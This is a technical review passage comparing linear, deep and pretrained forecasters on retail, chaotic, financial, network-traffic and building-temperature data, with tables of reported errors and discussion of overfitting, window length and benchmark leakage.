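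## Retail, chaotic, financial and network data

Daily and weekly cycles dominate most of the standard datasets, and a fixed linear map can reproduce a cycle. Other kinds of data are harder for a linear map to forecast. Retail sales depend on prices and promotions, chaotic systems follow nonlinear rules, stock returns are almost entirely noise, and network traffic combines cycles with irregular bursts.

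### Retail sales

The M5 dataset contains 30,490 series of daily product sales at Walmart, each 1,942 days long and many full of zeros. Chen and colleagues forecast 28 days from a 35-day window. They score the forecasts by comparing each error with the typical day-to-day change in the series, then averaging over single products and larger totals, with more weight on series that bring in more revenue. A score of 1 means the errors are roughly as large as those daily changes.

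Three of the models used only a product's own past sales. The other three also used past values of accompanying variables, such as the price.

| Model | Sees other variables | Parameters | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 1,000 | 1.045 | 0.983 |
| PatchTST | No | 26,700 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| TSMixer without feature mixing | No | 6,300 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| FEDformer | Yes | 1.7 million | 0.674 | 0.804 |
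| Autoformer | Yes | 471,000 | 0.640 | 0.742 |
| TSMixer | Yes | 189,000 | 0.605 | 0.737 |

Access to the right inputs mattered far more here than how a model computed its weights. PatchTST, which applies attention to a product's own past, had a test error less than 1% below Linear's, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. Feature mixing cut TSMixer's error by 23% by letting it use the other variables. Autoformer, a Transformer, did about as well as TSMixer.

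Extra inputs again lowered TSMixer's error. Adding fixed facts about each series, such as the store's location, reduced it from 0.737 to 0.657. Adding information known in advance, such as promotions, reduced it to 0.697, and adding both reduced it to 0.640. Fixed facts don't vary from day to day, so they can't show which days will be busy. They presumably help by letting the model treat different kinds of series differently, much as separate weights for each channel helped on Weather.

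With the same inputs, TFT, the network with both gates and attention, scored 0.670, 5% worse than TSMixer. On ETTh1, its error was almost twice TSMixer's. The smaller gap on M5 is consistent with TFT overfitting on ETTh1, which has about 60,000 training values compared with M5's 57 million. But M5 also includes the outside variables that TFT was designed to use, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the gap shrank. DeepAR, a recurrent network, scored 0.789 with these inputs, worse than TSMixer without them.

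The models that were given other variables did 16% to 22% worse in the test month than in the validation month, while the other three did slightly better. The researchers chose settings by validation error, which makes that error misleadingly low for flexible models. The effect of prices and events on sales may also have changed. One validation month and one test month are too little data to tell these explanations apart.

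### The M4 and M5 competitions

The M5 data come from a forecasting competition held in 2020. The strongest of the organisers' simple benchmarks was exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level for each product and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new value. The weights on past values, starting with the most recent, are therefore α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. As in a linear forecaster, each weight depends only on how far back the value is.

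This benchmark scored 0.671. *Which Deep Learner?* (Babai, Babai and Okamura, 2026) cites the organisers' finding that about 92.5% of entries failed to beat it and that the best entries used outside variables. The winner averaged several LightGBM models and scored 0.520, an improvement of 22%. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It is nonlinear but uses neither attention nor recurrence.

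The previous competition, M4, was held in 2018 and covered 100,000 series from many fields. Slawek Smyl of Uber won it by combining exponential smoothing with an LSTM. The smoothing was fitted to each series separately and handled the level and seasonal pattern, while the LSTM was shared across series and forecast the rest. This hybrid was about 9% more accurate than a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. All six entries that relied on machine learning alone were less accurate than that average.

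A lack of outside variables can't be the only reason Linear did so badly on M5. The exponential smoothing benchmark also used only past sales, yet it scored 0.671, much better than Linear's 0.983 and close to the 0.640 of TSMixer with every feature. The scores are for different months, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Linear and exponential smoothing is large.

Linear's short window and shared weights are likely causes. For a product that rarely sells, a good forecast averages over a long period. With α = 0.02, exponential smoothing puts only 51% of its total weight on the latest 35 days, and a 35-day window excludes the rest. Exponential smoothing also fitted a separate α to each product, while Linear applied one set of weights to all 30,490 series.

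### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long the error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An error that starts at 1% of the system's normal range reaches 20% after three Lyapunov times and equals the full range after about 4.6. The next table gives the error for three starting values.

| Starting error | After 1 Lyapunov time | After 3 | After 5 |
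|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 100% | No skill left |
| 1% | 2.7% | 20% | No skill left |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 15% |

Cutting the starting error tenfold extends the useful forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the model already is. A nonlinear model can therefore be 50 times as accurate as a cruder one at first but no better later, once both forecasts have diverged from the system's actual path. The logistic map in an earlier section is an extreme case, because a linear forecaster has no skill there even one step ahead. By contrast, most simulated systems change smoothly between closely spaced measurements, so a linear rule can at least extend the curve for a few steps.

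In *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 runs of each. The models received 312 time points and forecast the next 500, which is five Lyapunov times. The baselines included an LSTM, a Transformer, two MLP-based networks and an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay random. Linear regression provided a minimum standard for comparison.

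The best forecaster on average was FreeFM, Lim and colleagues' own method, which doesn't train a neural network at all. It stores observed steps from one state to the next, finds stored steps that began near the current state, and moves in a similar direction. The weight on stored step j is

αⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / 2c²) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ² / 2c²)

where dⱼ is the distance between the current state and that step, and c sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This is a softmax, and Lim and colleagues describe the method as soft attention over stored steps. (The full method adds a correction to this average.) FreeFM's forecasts stayed within the error limit for a little over one Lyapunov time on average, longer than those of any baseline. Even the best model thus lost accuracy well before the end of the five-Lyapunov-time horizon.

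FreeFM's weights depend entirely on the data, which is an advantage on these systems because what happens next depends on the current state, whatever its position in the window. The simulations also contain no measurement noise, so FreeFM can safely copy what followed a similar state. If c is very small, FreeFM repeats the nearest stored step, which in noisy data would include that step's noise. Lim and colleagues warn that FreeFM also performs worse when the stored steps cover the possible states too thinly, as happens in systems with many dimensions.

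At long horizons, forecasting the mean gives a low squared error, but the forecast looks nothing like the system's behavior. *Context parroting* (2025), which uses the same 135 systems, therefore argues that a forecaster should also reproduce long-run properties, such as how fast errors grow. On two such measures, FreeFM again did better than the baselines.

Pretraining, or training one network on many series before applying it to new ones, helps in forecasting chaotic systems if the training series are chaotic too. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that leading general-purpose pretrained forecasters performed poorly on unseen chaotic systems, although they had trained on more data than the specialised models. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two pretrained models on a simulated food chain. Panda, pretrained on chaotic systems, was accurate for several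 cycles and then became inaccurate. Chronos-2, a general-purpose model, had limited accuracy even at first.

### Quantum chaos

A linear model did better on a system that physicists also call chaotic. In *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics*, Perciavalle, Gallo and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of ten quantum bits from 500 starting states. They tracked the average state of each bit and the correlation between each pair, 55 quantities in all. DLinear and a Transformer used the first 500 time steps to forecast the next 300.

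DLinear's average error rose at first and then levelled off. The Transformer's error swung up and down, with peaks that grew towards the end of the forecast horizon. The Transformer was about as accurate as DLinear for roughly half the range of starting states, but much less accurate for states that lead to long-lived, regular oscillations. In the worst example, its error came close to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

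This doesn't show that attention was at fault, because DLinear's forecasts were direct while the Transformer's were iterated, so the Transformer's errors could compound. It had also been trained only on true previous values, never on inputs containing its own errors. Perciavalle and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A Transformer that forecasts directly would have made a fairer comparison.

DLinear's success makes sense given the physics. The equation for a quantum state is linear and two nearby states stay equally near, so quantum chaos does not involve the exponential growth of small differences described above. Each of the 55 quantities is a sum of sinusoids whose frequencies depend on the chain, not on its starting state. A fixed linear map can forecast sinusoids of known frequencies. The 500 steps are too few to separate all the frequencies exactly, but the map only had to work for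 300 steps and for starting states that differ in two numbers.

DLinear's one odd weakness was that it correctly predicted whether a quantity would rise or fall at the next step only about half the time, no better than chance. Its forecasts contained small, rapid wiggles, and smoothing them out raised this accuracy above 90% for many starting states. The wiggles may arise because each future step has its own row of weights, so nothing forces the errors at neighbouring steps to be similar.

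### Stock returns

Returns have very little predictable content, so strong regularisation should help. Suppose that a forecast has a correlation of ρ with the actual return, and that the forecasts are s times as large as the returns on a typical day. Compared with always forecasting zero, the share of squared error removed is

R² = 2ρs − s²

This is positive only if s is less than 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.02, even an informative forecast does worse than a forecast of zero unless it is less than 4% as large as a typical return. The best choice is s = ρ, which reduces the squared error by only 0.04%.

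Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested a wide range of models on daily US stock returns from 2001 to 2023. Each model used between 5 and 512 past daily returns of a stock to forecast the next one. They refitted the conventional models every year on all earlier data since 1990. The results here are from the paper's November 2026 revision.

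They then built a portfolio, each day buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the 10% with the lowest. The table gives its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by its standard deviation, before trading costs. CatBoost and XGBoost are tree methods similar to LightGBM, and Chronos is a pretrained Transformer from Amazon.

| Model | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
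|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| XGBoost | 5.74 | 6.48 | 5.80 | 5.66 |
| Ridge regression | 4.83 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 4.69 |
| Neural network, 8 hidden units | 4.32 | 4.59 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| Chronos, as released | −3.99 | −2.52 | 1.30 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, further trained on returns | −0.80 | −0.25 | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained only on returns | −0.07 | 2.56 | 4.89 | 5.42 |

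Ridge regression beat the small neural network but lost to the trees at every window length, so the linear model was not the best despite the weak signal. The trees could use nonlinear patterns in past returns while keeping their forecasts small. CatBoost, the representative tree model, had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03%, which means its squared error was slightly worse than that of a forecast of zero. It predicted the direction of the next return correctly about 51% of the time.

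The comparison shows little about how much a ridge penalty helps, because the model that Rahimikia and colleagues label ordinary least squares also penalizes squared weights. Its Sharpe ratios, between 4.82 and 4.87, were about the same as ridge's. The largest US training set has 131 million returns, but it covers only about 8,300 trading days and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so it has far fewer independent examples than returns.

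Chronos as released had an R² of −46.9% with a 5-day window. If its forecasts were uncorrelated with returns, this R² implies that they were 68% as large as the returns. They also tended to rank stocks in the wrong order. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the model extrapolated recent movements, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. Chronos applied patterns learned from other series to data that behave differently. It can't have overfitted these returns, because it had not trained on them.

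A forecaster can have a very low R² and still rank stocks well, because doubling every forecast changes R² but not the order of the stocks. Toto, another pretrained model, had an R² of −111% with a 512-day window but a Sharpe ratio of 6.10, close to CatBoost's. The best result, a Sharpe ratio of 7.62 with a 512-day window, came from a version of TimesFM, Google's pretrained model, that the researchers trained from scratch on global returns and company characteristics. Replacing the company data with artificial series gave similar gains, so the financial information was apparently not essential.

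An investor could not have earned these returns, because the portfolio trades every day and all the models in the cost tables lost money at trading costs of 0.4%. When stocks were weighted by company size, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was at most 0.55, which suggests that small companies provided most of the gains.

### Network traffic

Babai and colleagues compared 12 neural forecasters, including DLinear, on traffic from four computer networks. They summed the traffic over intervals ranging from five minutes to a day, which gave 11 datasets. All 12 models forecast directly. The table shows skill scores for some of the models. A skill score is the share of a naive forecast's squared error that a model removes, so a negative score means the model did worse than the naive forecast.

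| Model | Abilene, 5 min | Campus, 5 min | GÉANT, 15 min | Campus, 1 hour | CESNET, 1 hour | Abilene, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.36 | −4.44 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 | −2.08 |
| N-BEATS | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.61 | −4.15 |
| PatchTST | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| DLinear | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
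| TiDE | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

The recurrent encoder-decoder, which uses one LSTM to process the window and another to produce the forecast, did well at five-minute intervals. A simpler LSTM did worse, scoring −0.13 on Abilene and 0.30 on Campus. At longer intervals, DLinear, PatchTST and TiDE did better than the encoder-decoder. TiDE is an MLP with a direct linear path from the window to the forecast.

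Babai and colleagues attribute this to the data. Five-minute traffic fluctuates quickly and irregularly, which suits recurrent networks, while longer intervals smooth out these fluctuations and leave the cycles. But the length of the input window also differed. To save training time, they gave the five-minute models only eight hours of history, while the 15-minute models got a day and the hourly models a week. A linear forecaster can't copy yesterday's pattern if its input doesn't include yesterday. The short window may therefore partly explain DLinear's weak results at five minutes, and a test with a longer window could check this.

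Babai and colleagues rank DLinear first overall, with an average skill of 31.0% against 28.8% for PatchTST. But a plain average of the 11 scores in their heat map puts PatchTST ahead, at about 31% against 29% for DLinear, so the two are best treated as tied. Tuning was also uneven, because each search had about an hour, which was enough to try a median of 50 settings of DLinear but only three of TFT.

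The 12-hour Abilene series has only 382 points. On this series, the recurrent network's squared error was more than five times that of the naive forecast, while DLinear's was slightly lower than the naive forecast's. A series this short is easy to overfit, and another experiment by Babai and colleagues supports that explanation. When they cut the training data from 12 weeks to three, the error grew by about 6% for DLinear, TiDE and the patch-based Transformers, and by up to 50% for the recurrent networks, the plain Transformer, TFT and N-BEATS.

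The type of weights doesn't determine which group a model falls into, however. N-BEATS, a stack of ordinary layers with no gates or attention, needed as much data as the recurrent networks, while PatchTST, which uses attention, needed as little as DLinear.

Simple models also handled faulty data better. Leaving extreme values in the training data raised the error by 1.75% for DLinear and TiDE and by 7.5% for TFT. Replacing stretches of data with zeros raised it by 17% for DLinear and TiDE and by 76% for recurrent networks. Many short gaps did far more damage than a few long ones. A zero, like any unusual value, can change a recurrent network's gates and therefore the weights on all earlier values, whereas in a linear forecaster it affects only its own term in the sum.

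### Indoor temperature

Gokhman (2025), in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, forecast the temperature inside a building using only inputs such as the weather and thermostat settings, without past indoor temperatures. The models forecast 96 temperatures from 96 steps of these inputs. Unlike most of the comparisons so far, this one includes training errors.

| Model | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
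| NLinear | 0.062 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| DLinear | 0.066 | 0.474 | 0.549 |
| Linear | 0.068 | 0.488 | 0.563 |
| Transformer | 0.033 | 0.530 | 1.437 |
| Autoformer | 0.084 | 0.620 | 0.737 |

NLinear had the lowest error on both validation and test data. The plain Transformer had about half NLinear's training error but a 14% higher validation error, which is the pattern overfitting produces. Its test error looks far worse, but that figure is unreliable because the paper lists identical test errors for Informer. Gokhman also could score only part of the official test set and reported only one result per model.

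Autoformer, by contrast, had higher error than the linear models even on the training data, so fitting noise can't be its main problem. It either failed to train well or could not represent the right relation.

All the models did much worse after the training period. NLinear's error rose more than sevenfold between training and validation. A linear model with 36,105 training examples should not fit that much noise, so most of the rise must come from distribution shift. The Transformer probably overfitted as well, but the change in conditions raised every model's error by far more than the gap between the models.

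### Which properties of the data predicted the winner

Outside variables, such as prices and promotions, made the clearest difference. On M5, the good neural forecasters used them and the poor ones did not, and the competition's best entries used them too. A linear model could also take these inputs, but it would add up their effects, so it could not learn, for example, that a discount matters more just before a holiday unless someone supplied that combination as an extra input.

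Linear models had an advantage on data with regular cycles when the window was long enough to contain them, as in the hourly network data. The pattern can look complicated, as in the quantum chain, as long as its frequencies stay the same. Other methods had an advantage on classical chaotic systems because of the nonlinearity, but only for the first few Lyapunov times.

The length of the training history was a better guide than noise to whether simple models could match complex ones. Forecasts that were too large did poorly on noisy data, but decision trees, not ridge regression, usually predicted stock returns best. On 382 points of network traffic, DLinear and PatchTST were slightly more accurate than a naive forecast, while the recurrent network and N-BEATS were far less accurate. On the 57 million values of M5, TFT came close to the best model.

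## Forecasters pretrained on many series

If deep networks lose to linear models because they overfit small datasets, training them on far more series should make them at least as accurate. Pretrained forecasters, which learn from series in many fields, let researchers check this. Users usually apply them to their own data without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. A network that has never trained on a series can't have fitted its noise, so if a simple model still forecasts that series better, overfitting to it can't be the reason.

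### Forecasting an unfamiliar series

Google released its pretrained model TimesFM-3 in August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes its design. The training data contain more than a trillion time points from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. The network normalises each series, cuts it into patches of 32 values, and passes them through 20 Transformer layers with about 330 million parameters in total. Some layers apply attention along time and others across series. The network then forecasts the whole horizon at once.

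A fixed linear map could not forecast many kinds of series well, because it would have to use the same weights for electricity demand and for shop sales. For the earlier sinusoids of unknown frequency, the best fixed linear map was the one that always predicted the mean. A pretrained network has to infer how a series behaves from the input window, so the weights it gives past values must depend on the values in that window.

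A simple case shows what the other series contribute. Suppose that in every series each value is φ times the previous one plus noise, and that φ varies between series around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A window of n values gives an estimate φ̂ with a variance of about (1 − φ²)/n. For φ = 0.7 and n = 24, that is 0.021, against a variance of 0.04 between series. The best compromise gives φ̂ a share of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.021) = 0.65 and the average the rest:

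weight on the last value = 0.65 · φ̂ + 0.35 · 0.5

If the window gives an estimate φ̂ of 0.9, the forecaster should use 0.76, which cuts the variance of the estimate by about a third. With 200 values, the weight on φ̂ is 0.94 and the variance falls by only 6%. A classical method that fits each series alone uses φ̂ unchanged, while a pretrained network can learn the average and spread of φ from its training series. The network's advantage should therefore be largest on short series.

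### Rankings on broad test collections

Two large collections of tasks are now the main tests for pretrained forecasters. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 datasets in seven domains, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years, according to *t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model of the same name. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks include outside variables such as prices. About two-thirds of those datasets come from energy, cloud computing and retail.

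Both collections use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average change from one season to the next in the series' past. They then compare each model with seasonal naive, a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. On fev-bench, the result is a skill score:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / seasonal naive's error)

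A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another gets a skill of zero.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that in September 2026, TimesFM-3, two versions of Amazon's Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 held the top five places among 29 methods on fev-bench. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, although it is a general model for tables of data with no training specific to time series. It treats forecasting as a regression on calendar and seasonal features. Its ranking suggests that inferring a relation from a few hundred examples is a general skill that a network can acquire without training on time series.

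*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) altered series from both collections by strengthening features such as trends and seasonal patterns. TimesFM-3 again did best, with the lowest error on at least five of eight features in every test. The tests covered short, medium and long horizons on GIFT-Eval, and a subset of fev-bench. The competing models included Chronos-2, Toto 2.0 and Moirai 2, but the only baselines were naive rules.

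Pretrained models beat such rules by a large margin. *Reverso* (2026) reports a GIFT-Eval score of 0.706 for a pretrained model designed for efficiency, compared with 1 for seasonal naive. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports that classical methods and models trained on a single dataset generally do worse than pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, especially at longer horizons.

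The margin over a good linear model is less certain. A carefully tuned linear regression beat the older Chronos Base on GIFT-Eval, so a lead over the usual linear baselines may partly reflect poor tuning of those baselines. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) found a similar problem in earlier comparisons, where the automatic ARIMA baseline could use at most five past values, far fewer than the pretrained networks received. A plain autoregression was a stronger baseline once its window length was tuned to the data.

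### Leaked test data

Most public datasets are old enough that a pretrained model may have trained on them. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

fev-bench relies on developers to report any overlap, and a version of the same dataset at another frequency does not count. Shchur and colleagues, some of whom also developed Chronos-2, argue that no public benchmark can do better at present, because detecting leaks automatically remains an unsolved problem.

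*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes an ordinary Transformer that matches the leading models on GIFT-Eval thanks to a good training recipe. A second version had the lowest errors of all, but its training data overlap with 23 of the 97 test cases, so the paper treats its score as a measure of the benefit of familiar data and not as a zero-shot result. *Reverso* likewise excludes a version of Chronos-2 from its main comparison because that version had trained on datasets in GIFT-Eval.

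### Simulated series and recent data

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating new series. They used nine processes at four lengths from 24 to 200 steps, with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, and forecast the next 12 steps of each series. The main classical method for comparison was AutoARIMA. An ARIMA model forecasts from past values (or their changes) and past forecast errors, using weights that stay fixed after fitting. AutoARIMA chooses the number of terms for each series.

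TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations. A classical method had the lowest in the other 20, and in ten of those it was AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3 was never more than 31% worse than the best method, while AutoARIMA was up to 122% worse.

On short series without a seasonal cycle, the results fit the calculation above. For the simplest process, with φ = 0.7 and 24 observations, an ARIMA model given the correct number of terms had an error of 1.351, and TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.417. AutoARIMA, which had to choose the number of terms itself, had errors 10% to 14% higher than the correctly specified model on this and two similar processes, which puts its error on the simplest process at roughly 1.5. The simple model fitted noise, and the pretrained network avoided much of the resulting error.

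By contrast, on a process with a slowly changing yearly cycle, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's when at least 48 months of history were available. Even seasonal naive, which copies the value from 12 months earlier, beat TimesFM-3 at all four history lengths. TimesFM-3 had never trained on these series, so it can't have overfitted them. One fixed set of weights is right for this process, and the earlier argument that attention has difficulty copying by position would explain the result. However, Ebrahim and colleagues caution that their design cannot show why the model behaves as it does. The classical methods also had an advantage because they were given the cycle's 12-month length. But giving TimesFM-3 the time of year as an extra input increased its error in seven of eight seasonal cases.

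Pretraining can also bias a model towards patterns that a new series doesn't follow. In a test with a 48-step horizon, one set of series had grown and then levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 and Chronos-2 a fall to 146. TimesFM-3's error was 8.37, against 1.11 for repeating the last value. The original Chronos made a similar mistake on stock returns, where it seems to have extrapolated recent movements.

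Ebrahim and colleagues tested the models on real data that the models could not have memorised, by forecasting 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the medians were closer, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average, including short-term interest rates, where it extended the cuts of 2024 much too far. Pretraining on more than a trillion points gave TimesFM-3 no advantage here over a model fitted to 240 observations. This result would be expected if both methods had found most of the predictable patterns in these series, but they could also have tied because they missed the same patterns.

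### The length of the history

If pretraining helps by reducing overfitting, it should help less when a series has a long history of its own. Ebrahim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition by hiding all but the latest observations. The table gives the MASE at an 18-month horizon. The classical average combines ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, a related smoothing method.

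| Model | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Classical average | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3's lead over AutoARIMA | 11% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

The lead shrinks as predicted, but fitted noise is only part of the reason. A 24-month series contains just two yearly cycles, and in the simulations AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model at that length. It underfit by leaving out the yearly cycle. A pretrained network can recognise a yearly cycle from two repetitions because it was trained on thousands of others.

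The methods that tied at full length missed some of what could be predicted. On the same series, FFORMA, which came second in M4 in 2018, had an error of 0.889, 4% lower than TimesFM-3's. It takes a weighted average of forecasts from classical methods, with weights based on features of the series.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Larger pretrained models are not consistently more accurate. This table, also from Ebrahim and colleagues' tests, gives each model's MASE on the M4 series with full history. It also gives the highest ratio of each model's error to the best method's error across the 36 simulated combinations.

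| Model | Parameters | M4 error | Worst ratio in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 35 million | 0.916 | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 0.917 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 million | 0.971 | 3.06 |
| TimesFM-3 | 330 million | 0.929 | 1.31 |

TiRex, the smallest model, did best on M4. TimesFM-3 was the most dependable in the simulations, but it is also the newest and had different training data, so its size may not be the reason. Chronos-Bolt did worst on M4 even though it may have had an unfair advantage, because the original Chronos models were trained on all but the final 18 months of these series.

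Chakraborty, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Scaling Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight large models, including Moirai and Moment, with five small Transformers trained for the task, including PatchTST and iTransformer. They concluded that pretraining helps in some settings and that simpler models remain competitive in others. They did not test a linear model, so their results can't settle whether pretrained models outperform linear ones. To save computing time, they also used the small versions of Moirai and Moment, with 14 million and 125 million parameters.

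### Forecasters built on language models

Three of the large models in that comparison adapt a language model to forecasting, in the hope that what it learned from sequences of words will help it predict sequences of numbers. In 2024, Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They removed the language model from three such forecasters, or replaced it with a single attention layer or Transformer block. In most cases, the forecasts were at least as accurate as before.

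The models that now lead fev-bench train on numerical data instead, but *Chronicle* (2026) used a single network for both text and time series. The network scored 0.978 on GIFT-Eval, slightly better than seasonal naive. After further training on examples that mixed text with series, its score worsened to 1.053, although it got better at tasks that need both. Text may help when it contains information about the future, but neither result suggests that training on text helps a network forecast from past values alone.

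### ARIMA with careful preprocessing

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, argue that simple models often lose because of how researchers fit them and not because of what they can represent. One of their examples is Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, who describe the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database. For each series, the system:

1. estimates the effects of holidays and removes them;
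2. removes isolated spikes and dips;
3. separates out the daily, weekly and yearly cycles;
4. corrects for sudden changes in level;
5. fits a small ARIMA model to what remains.

The forecast adds the ARIMA result to the expected cycles and holiday effects. Cheng and colleagues report an average error 17% below that of the second-best model on the Monash archive, a collection of 42 datasets.

Montero-Manso and Scharth write that this matches or beats pretrained models. The evidence is thin, because the comparison appears to include only one pretrained model, a small one, and none of the current leaders. The 17% also depends heavily on a few datasets. On Sunspot, a single series, ARIMA_PLUS has an error of 0.00173 and NLinear 0.089. That one result is enough to put ARIMA_PLUS 9% ahead of NLinear in a geometric mean over 41 datasets. The average ranks among more than 20 models are closer, at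 8.5 for ARIMA_PLUS and 9.6 for the next model.

On hourly traffic from 862 sensors, NLinear, a linear forecaster with shared weights, had a lower error than ARIMA_PLUS (0.913 against 0.964). On 181 short yearly series from the M1 competition, its error was much higher (8.475 against 3.429). Even a linear forecaster can overfit badly with so little data. Cheng and colleagues also found that letting ARIMA use more terms made its forecasts slightly worse.

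Preprocessing also affects comparisons between networks. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) warns that most benchmarks don't standardise it, so a model may outperform others because of undisclosed data preparation rather than its architecture.

### Training on simulated series alone

Montero-Manso and Scharth's own method separates the benefit of better fitting from that of a more flexible model. They simulated a huge number of series from exponential smoothing models with randomly chosen parameters, including versions with a trend and a seasonal cycle, and trained a network, Neural-ETS, to forecast them. Its training included no real data, so all the patterns it learned came from a classical model. The next table compares its median percentage error on the 1,001 series of the M1 competition with those of Chronos-2 and Winters' method, a form of exponential smoothing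 entered in the original competition.

| Horizon | Neural-ETS | Winters | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 18 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

Neural-ETS beat Chronos-2 at every horizon in the table, and Winters' method matched or beat Chronos-2 at all but one. The comparison favours Neural-ETS somewhat, because Montero-Manso and Scharth matched their simulations to the yearly, quarterly and monthly data in M1, while Chronos-2 has to work on data of every kind.

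The same class of models, fitted to each series by maximum likelihood, had an average percentage error of 18.55, against 17.33 for Neural-ETS. Much of this gap comes from the fitting criterion. Maximum likelihood focuses on errors one step ahead, and a conventional fit that minimised errors one to three steps ahead had an average percentage error of 17.63. Neural-ETS improved on that by less than 2%.

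They also found that the network's forecasts beat maximum likelihood more often as the number of simulated training series grew. The network needed fewer training series when the series to be forecast were short and the model had one parameter instead of three. They expect maximum likelihood to be hard to beat on very long series, as the calculation with φ suggests.

In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained networks on series simulated from seasonal ARIMA models and tested them on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. According to Montero-Manso and Scharth, these networks beat AutoARIMA, which chooses from the same family of models. AutoARIMA picks one model and treats its estimated weights as correct, while the network in effect averages over all the models that could have produced the input window. Test data leaking into training can't explain this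 gain, because the networks trained only on simulated series.

Montero-Manso and Scharth also cite evidence that networks trained across many series often have a higher error than ARIMA or exponential smoothing on the data used for fitting, but a lower error on new data. In those cases the classical models overfit, since each learns from a single series that may have only a few dozen values. On most of the standard long-horizon datasets, a linear forecaster can estimate its weights from thousands of windows, so there is much less overfitting for pretraining to reduce.
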